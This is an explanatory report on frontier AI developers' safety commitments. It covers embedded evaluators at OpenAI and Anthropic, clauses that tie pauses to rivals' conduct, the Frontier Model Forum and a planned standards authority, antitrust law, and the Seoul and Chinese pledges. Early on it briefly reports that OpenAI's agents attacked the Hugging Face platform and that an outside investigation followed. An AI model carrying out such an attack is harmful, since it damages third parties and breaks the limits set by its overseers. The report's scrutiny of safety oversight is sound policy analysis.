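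Many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

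Even so, the programme goes further than OpenAI's previous arrangement. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a third researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered worse than a human researcher's. A team that stays for months can review more of the evidence without relying on AI agents and follow up on what it finds.

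Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord of September, a weaker commitment, and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. He thinks Anthropic has not provided full employee-like access either, because both companies have intellectual property to protect.

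Anthropic's programme also gives evaluators uneven access. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

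The other large developers have taken smaller steps. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right" but outlined no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Google, Meta and xAI also agreed to independent evaluations as signatories of the White House accord. A company can arrange such evaluations without giving anyone employee-like access. By the end of November 2026, one rival had made the same promise as Anthropic and partly carried it out, while the others had accepted a looser one.

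### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals down

A rival-contingent clause lets a developer relax its promise if a competitor does not keep an equivalent one. OpenAI added one in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

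To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions rule out secret or unlimited cuts to safeguards. But the condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as more companies drop their safeguards, because each additional company that does so adds less to the overall risk.

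Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A note in the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

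Under Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If two developers both have such a clause and neither has a significant lead, neither has to pause.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind's adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because those safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers did so. Meta's framework of the same month depends less directly on competitors. It sets risk thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor has already released a model that makes the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model may no longer meet the threshold, even though Meta has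 not formally relaxed its thresholds.

### How one exit can release the next

These clauses connect promises that companies made separately. Suppose labs A, B and C have each promised to keep certain safeguards. If all three keep them, doing so is worth 1 more to A than dropping them, 2 more to B and 5 more to C. Each rival that drops its safeguards lowers this value by 3, because it takes customers from the labs that keep theirs. A lab that breaks its promise loses 2 in reputation, but a lab that relaxes its promise under a rival-contingent clause loses nothing.

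Now suppose A runs short of money, and the value of keeping its safeguards falls to −3. A breaks its promise, because losing 2 in reputation is better than losing 3 by keeping the safeguards.

| Lab | Value of keeping safeguards if both rivals do | If A has dropped them | If A and B have dropped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | −1 | – |
| C | 5 | 2 | −1 |

Without a clause, B keeps its safeguards, since it would lose 1 by keeping them and 2 by breaking its promise. C still gains 2, so it also keeps its safeguards, and only A drops them.

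With the clause, B can drop its safeguards without penalty, so it does. C would have stayed if only A had left, but after B's exit it would lose 1 by staying, so it uses its clause too. One lab's financial trouble has ended all three promises, although only A has broken its promise. If the clause applied only after two rivals had dropped their safeguards, B and C would both have stayed.

OpenAI's conditions would soften this result but not prevent it. If all three labs start at 10 on a 0-to-10 scale of protectiveness and A falls to 4, B and C could both fall to 5 and still be more protective than A.

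The slide is also hard to reverse, because any lab that restored its safeguards alone would be worse off. Even if A's finances recover, A would lose 5, B would lose 4 and C would lose 1.

A clause that requires a lab to tighten its safeguards when others do can have the opposite effect. Suppose B has promised to restore its safeguards as soon as any rival does. If C goes first, B has to follow, because it would lose 1 by keeping this promise and 2 by breaking it. A then gains 1 by joining them. C has good reason to go first, because it ends up with 5 instead of losing 1.

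Anthropic's revised policy also commits the company to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, according to TIME magazine. Altman's pledge had a similar effect, although no earlier clause required OpenAI to respond. But the example assumes everyone can see whether B has really restored its safeguards. When a promise is as vague as "employee-like access", a company can claim to have matched it while offering less.

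### Whether a lone pause would help

Defenders of clauses that depend on rivals argue that a careful company may increase the danger by stopping alone. If it pauses while others continue, the least careful developers may set the pace, and the careful company loses influence over customers, recruits and policy. Amodei also rejects a general halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

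The strength of this defence depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to lead, and the chance of a disaster is 2% if the careful lab leads and 6% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 4%. If the careful lab pauses and nothing else changes, the careless one leads and the risk rises to 6%. But if the careless lab feels less pressure and takes more time, its risk might fall to 3%, and the pause would have lowered the overall risk. Nobody has measured these numbers for real companies, and a developer that wants to continue has a reason to assume that its rivals won't slow down.

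Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. A developer that objects only to pausing alone should be willing to promise a pause that takes effect once its rivals agree to pause too. If it would refuse to make that promise, competition is not its main reason for continuing.

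Under these clauses, each company also decides whether a rival has been careless or whether its own lead is large enough to pause. It has a commercial interest in the answer and usually cannot observe the rival's internal work. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if they were allowed to publish what they found about a company's safeguards. In his September essay, Amodei argued that permanent evaluators would help companies set standards together, because each could verify what the others were doing.

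## From the Frontier Model Forum to a planned standards authority

Competitors that want common standards usually set up an industry body to write them. The Frontier Model Forum has filled that role for AI developers since 2023. Three of its six members are now planning a standards body that would have a larger role in testing and audits than the Forum has.

### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

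When the founders announced the Forum, they pledged to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three kinds of conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It needs a safety record, which includes publicly acknowledging the risks of frontier models, publishing guidelines for reducing them and having a review process that may delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

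A company can meet the capability condition without matching the leading model. For membership, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 60 on a range of tests and today's leader scores 80, a company whose model scores 65 would meet the condition. The threshold rises as newer models pass the 12-month mark, so a company has to keep improving its models to stay above it.

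The Forum does not promise to admit every company that meets its conditions. Members' representatives make up its operating board, so existing members probably control who joins, which makes the Forum a case of exclusive membership. Members can also use their judgment in applying the safety condition, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's review process would stop a profitable release.

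Amazon and Meta passed these tests in May 2024. The Forum still had the same six members when its director testified to Congress in June 2026, and the announcements in its *Publications* include no later arrival. xAI is the most obvious American developer missing. It is unclear whether xAI ever applied, so its absence could be due to exclusion, free-riding or lack of interest.

The Forum is also small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, too little to pay for large-scale testing of its members' models. Most of its public output is advice, including 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026.

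The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the four founding companies and several philanthropies support. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. The test's makers let safety teams, regulators and academics outside the Forum use it. A developer can therefore benefit from some of the Forum's work without joining or paying.

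### What members tell each other

Other benefits are for members only. In March 2025 all six companies signed an agreement to share certain safety and security information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes what it covers, which is flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and the legal protections.

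By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum did not publish how many reports members had exchanged or which companies supplied them, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six contribute.

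A group can make sharing worthwhile for a company that would refuse a two-party exchange. In the earlier example, one developer turned down a deal because it would lose 0.3 and gain only 0.2 from its partner's reports. In a group of six, it would receive reports from five partners. If each partner's reports are worth 0.2 and its total loss from preparing its own is still 0.3, its net gain is 0.7. But the Forum's voluntary agreement allows members to share without requiring it, so the developer could gain 1.0 by reading everyone else's reports and contributing none.

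The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats this kind of information sharing and formal incident reporting as separate tools, and warns that a system built to do both may be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. Engineers at another lab may need a quick, confidential warning about a new jailbreak, while a regulator investigating an accident needs a full account, including facts the company would rather keep quiet.

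The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. These companies would then receive warnings, but they would have less reason to join unless they had to contribute reports of their own.

### The AI Alliance and Meta's double membership

In December 2023, five months after the Forum's launch, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance with more than 50 companies, universities and research organisations. Its early members included AMD, Intel, Oracle and Hugging Face, but none of the Forum's four founders.

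The Alliance promotes open AI development, in which developers publish models, code or data for others to use and modify. Supporters argue that this lets far more researchers find flaws and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. The main safety objection is that developers cannot recall published model weights and that users can remove the safeguards. The Alliance planned to build open models and tools for testing them, support AI hardware and train more people in the field.

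Meta joined the Forum in May 2024 and stayed in the Alliance, which had looked like a rival to the Forum. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the Forum would let the company continue its work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem", the Frontier Model Forum reported. Meta could meet the Forum's conditions and still publish model weights, because a company can review a model for danger before releasing it openly.

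The two bodies therefore do not meet the test for a split. The Alliance set no competing terms, for example on when a developer must delay a release, so Meta did not have to choose between two sets of safety rules. The Alliance is better understood as a coalition for open development that also does some safety work.

The two groups could come into conflict over future rules. For example, a company that sells access through its own servers could meet a requirement to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, but a company that had published the model's weights could not. Meta belonged to both groups, so the Forum's conditions had not forced developers to choose between them by 2024, though a stricter body might.

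### Plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026. He wanted the United States to lead a standards organisation modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, instead of a federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). It would test the most powerful systems before public release. Hassabis thought it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire technical staff and pay for computing power.

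On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most public details of the design, including most of those below, come from a report that The Information published nine days later, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. They said the companies had tentatively chosen the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

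The authority would support outside groups that test models before release, and would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors and define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Those definitions could settle disputes like the one over what "employee-like access" means.

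The working group had not agreed whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies also had not said what the authority could do to a developer that failed a test or hid an incident.

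The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's report (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three developers to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved. This gave large companies that objected to the plan something close to a veto over federal oversight. The three developers still went ahead without them, so the resulting body may have fewer members and no government supervisor.

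The membership rules were still undecided in September. The Information's sources did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the authority could later set a capability level and apply its standards to any model that reached it. A developer might therefore face tests it had no vote on, although a voluntary body could not force it to take them.

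The reports name only three companies as planning the authority, and all three belong to the Forum. An authority with only these members would be a smaller group inside the Forum. If xAI joined the authority but not the Forum, their memberships would partly overlap instead. Neither arrangement would create rival blocs unless companies outside the authority wrote a competing standard.

The choice of leaders could affect whether those companies trust the planned authority. For chief executive, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates. METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes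 would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do METR's kind of work. But few people understand frontier testing well enough for the job, and many of them already have ties to the labs.

Some people doubt that a new body is necessary. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, urged Congress in June to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Within months, half of the Forum's members were planning another organisation. His advice concerned only information sharing, though, and the Forum does not certify auditors. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up new bodies, without solving the underlying problem.

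The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They may therefore choose their auditors before the industry has common qualifications for them.

Congress could also legislate before the industry plan takes effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, would rely on independent organisations to check developers' work, so an industry scheme for qualifying auditors could be useful to the regulator. The third, the SAFE AI bill, would place government evaluators inside the companies,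 leaving less for an industry authority to do.

### Why brokers belong to FINRA

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only such association for general brokerage. It can inspect, fine and expel its members, and an expelled firm loses the right to do most business with the public.

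The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, also supervises FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. This gives smaller competitors some protection if FINRA's larger members try to use the rules against them.

Membership was voluntary at first. In 1938 Congress authorised associations of dealers, which led to FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. The law attracted members by letting them deny outsiders the discounts that dealers usually gave one another. A dealer that stayed out had to buy from members at the same price as the general public, which made it hard to compete. In 1983 Congress required the remaining outsiders to join.

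Without such a law, an AI authority could not impose a penalty larger than the value of membership. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a lab because customers trust the authority's certificate. If the authority fines the lab 15 a year, the lab does better by leaving, since it can still sell its models. A broker would pay the same fine, because it would lose its whole business if it left.

The AI authority could enforce stricter rules if membership were worth more. Insurers might charge certified developers less, or government departments might buy only from them. Members could also try to pressure other labs into joining, for example by agreeing not to sell cloud computing to uncertified ones. That would resemble the dealers' old discount rule, but no act of Congress permits it, so the excluded labs could sue under antitrust law.

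### Standards, pauses and antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, without considering their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The challenger first has to show harm. The companies can then point to a benefit, and the challenger can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

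Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to common testing methods, auditor qualifications and warnings about jailbreaks. These can save companies money and help customers compare products. The details still matter, because a warning about a dangerous new capability may also reveal a company's release plans to a rival. The Forum keeps its exchanges narrow partly for this reason, and Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust law allows competitors to share.

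Companies can also misuse a standard to shut out a competing technology. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic. They recruited new members for a standards association, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and had them vote against approving plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel producers were not immune from antitrust liability. Makers of open models could bring a similar complaint if makers of closed models dominated a vote on safety rules.

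A 2004 law gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and the law can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses instead of the usual triple amount. But it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal, and it does not protect the companies that take part. An authority run by three developers for themselves would struggle to qualify.

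An agreed pause is harder to defend under antitrust law than a shared test. If several labs agree to release nothing for six months, they limit supply and make customers wait for better products. A court might treat this like any other agreement to restrict output and rule it illegal outright.

The rule of reason might not help much either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the rule of reason does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Labs that defended a pause by saying the race between them is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

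Labs would face less antitrust risk if they agreed on a test that every model must pass before release. One lab might need two months to pass it and another six, but they would still be competing to do so. A lab that decides entirely on its own to pause has made no agreement. A promise to pause once rivals do is riskier, because rivals could turn it into an agreement by accepting it.

Antitrust authorities also have reason to be wary of joint safety work. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Competitors who agree not to move ahead of one another can slow safety improvements as easily as dangerous products.

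Anthropic has proposed an antitrust waiver for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI believes companies do not need one. OpenAI's position is reasonable for most testing standards and security warnings, but an agreed pause would probably need legal protection. A promise by federal agencies not to sue would protect companies only partly, since customers, competitors and state governments could still bring cases. Congress can provide broader protection. In 2020, for example, the Defense Production Act allowed makers of medical supplies to coordinate under government supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement for AI would have to keep labs from using safety meetings to discuss prices or divide up customers.

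### Whether the rules protect incumbents

On 13 September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to those companies deciding who may help write them. Cohere had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, so it did not oppose voluntary safety agreements in general. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has similarly charged that the safety campaign protects incumbents.

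Fixed costs lend the charge some support. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% at one that earns $100 million. The planned authority's founders would also have a say in which tests count and who may carry them out. In the exclusion model, members gain by keeping other firms out, and some critics fear the plan would exclude open-source developers in particular.

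A rule that helps large companies can still prevent accidents. The authority would begin with its founders' own models, and a threshold based on capability could spare smaller developers the cost of tests their models do not need. The three companies had also asked for federal oversight, which would have reduced their control. That request is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems, because established companies often prefer regulation they have helped to write.

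The rules on fees and voting will be better evidence. If the authority charged each company 0.1% of its revenue for an audit, the larger company in the example would still pay $10 million, but the smaller one would pay $100,000. The founders would then cover most of the cost of auditing their smaller competitors, which a cartel would have little reason to do.

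## The Seoul commitments and the separate Chinese pledges

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments co-hosted an AI summit and recruited companies from six countries to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the nearest thing to a worldwide pledge. Most large Chinese developers did not sign. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies made similar promises at home.

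### Who signed in Seoul

The British government called the commitments "a historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but by April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a document by a deadline, which outsiders could check more easily than the earlier promise.

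AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the first sixteen signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added more names on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris. By the end of that year there were twenty:

| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
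|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral | – |

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he thinks the companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. DeepSeek and Alibaba still had not signed by mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI.

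### What the signatories promised

The Seoul text begins with eight general practices that closely match the eight White House commitments of 2023. Companies that signed only in Seoul, such as xAI and Zhipu, therefore made much the same promises as the White House signatories.

The new duty was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, check how close its models were to them, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. For example, a company might decide that no model should give a novice decisive help with a biological weapon, then test each model for that ability and add safeguards as the ability grew. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

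The companies kept a lot of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach if they publicly explain why. They may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The text includes no penalties and no provision for an inspector. It applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so it is unclear whether a signatory that has fallen behind still has to produce a framework.

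### Who has published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR had counted only three in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025, and the number did not change over the next nine months. The deadline seems to have hurried companies that were willing to publish, but the rest felt little pressure to catch up after it passed.

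Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Those nine include three from China, none of which published one. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. The Forum requires its members to publish safety guidelines, so they had a second reason to comply.

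METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies may have had little to report. Inflection, for instance, had lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit.

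The companies that missed the deadline faced no formal consequence and remained signatories. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral had the lowest overall score of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. But for safety frameworks, Z.ai got the same D− as Alibaba, which had never promised to publish one, while xAI, which had published one, got a D. The index attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation, so breaking the promise did little to lower Z.ai's grade in this index.

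Despite Z.ai's silence, its chief executive has publicly acknowledged the danger, signing a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute criticises the company for leaving such risks to government guidance. If the company expects the state to set limits, it has less reason to publish its own.

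Part of the promise is no longer voluntary for some American signatories, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

### How far the frameworks agree

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
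| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks differ most on the parts that could delay a product and least on general management. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, although thresholds are central to the Seoul text. Only six of the twenty signatories had thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of the six belong to the Forum.

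Even frameworks with thresholds can treat the same model differently. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has no such fixed baseline. If several public models already help novices far more than the tools of 2021 did, a new model no better than those could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Cohere's framework focuses instead on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

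*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks in more detail, and the median score was about 18%. The commitments were often too vague for the researchers to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The low scores partly reflect a demanding scale, since even a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would score only 54%. But a company at the median could reach that score without anyone inventing a new safety method.

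METR's count of halting conditions was soon out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding clauses that make a pause depend on what rivals do. Of the six companies with all three elements, that leaves only Microsoft and G42, which the institute's index does not cover. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. A company could reply that the text allows its approach to "evolve" if it explains why, but removing the last-resort promise is hard to describe as a new approach to keeping it.

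### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese consortium under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched its own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. A think tank within the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced them. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists seventeen first signatories:

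- Developers of large language models: 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and Volcano Engine, which belongs to ByteDance.
- Other AI and software companies: 360, Ant, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.
- Telecommunications companies: China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and Huawei.

Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed both the Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments first. 01.AI and MiniMax probably signed the Chinese pledge first, since Singer still counted Zhipu as the only Chinese company in the Seoul agreement in late January 2025.

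The Chinese text has six commitments, covering safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. He sees this as an example of how China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before it joins an international one, as it did two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

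Chinese companies also had a practical reason to sign the domestic commitments. The same industry alliance had produced a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A developer could therefore see the new commitments as an early draft of the law and sign them to stay on good terms with the ministry that might enforce it.

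A revised version appeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions with government support. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now included preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but no longer mentioned AI agents or robots. A new seventh commitment committed companies to international exchanges on how to identify and reduce risks.

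Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo and ZTE joined in that round. Concordia AI adds these five companies to the original seventeen, for a total of twenty-two. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), however, reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Both could be right if the organisers carried over the first signatures without asking companies to sign again, but DeepSeek may not accept the revised text.

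Outsiders can learn little about whether these companies keep their promises. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025 and later published short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little about what any particular company does. The Seoul commitments produced a better public record, since anyone can see which signatories have a framework and read it.

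### The two texts compared

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Appoint a safety leader and team, and manage risks throughout development and use |
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | Set "realistic" risk baselines |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot stay below the thresholds | No equivalent |
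| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with attention to uses such as healthcare and finance |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure, and prepare for incidents |
| Open models | No specific duty | Adopt suitable safety measures |
| Transparency | Publish a framework, report on how it works and share more with governments | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
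| Outside involvement | Explain what part governments, academics and others play | Share experience internationally (added in 2025) |

The largest difference is that a Chinese signatory can release a model it knows exceeds its own baseline without clearly breaking its pledge. Singer suggests that firm red lines looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The Chinese pledges go further on data and infrastructure, and they also address open models, which matter more to developers like DeepSeek.

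The terms of the two texts do not conflict, and three companies have signed both, so any split between the groups is weak. One thorough round of testing before release could meet the testing terms of both texts. A company that had met the Chinese terms would still have to add thresholds and a stopping rule to meet the Seoul terms.

The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge also differ less in practice than in wording. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds, so their documents may require little more on this point than the Chinese pledge does. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. They tested 18 models against it. A Chinese developer that wanted to meet the Seoul terms could adopt those red lines without relying on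 a foreign document.

The two groups therefore differ mainly in their members. If DeepSeek is included, nineteen companies signed only the Chinese text, seventeen signed only the Seoul text, and three signed both. The choice of host explains much of this split, since every signatory of the Chinese text is Chinese and its sponsor can influence how they are regulated. The three companies that signed both connect the groups only weakly, because none has published the framework that the Seoul text requires. Singer had hoped that many more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments in time for the Paris summit, but only 01.AI and MiniMax did.

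### New pledges in New Delhi

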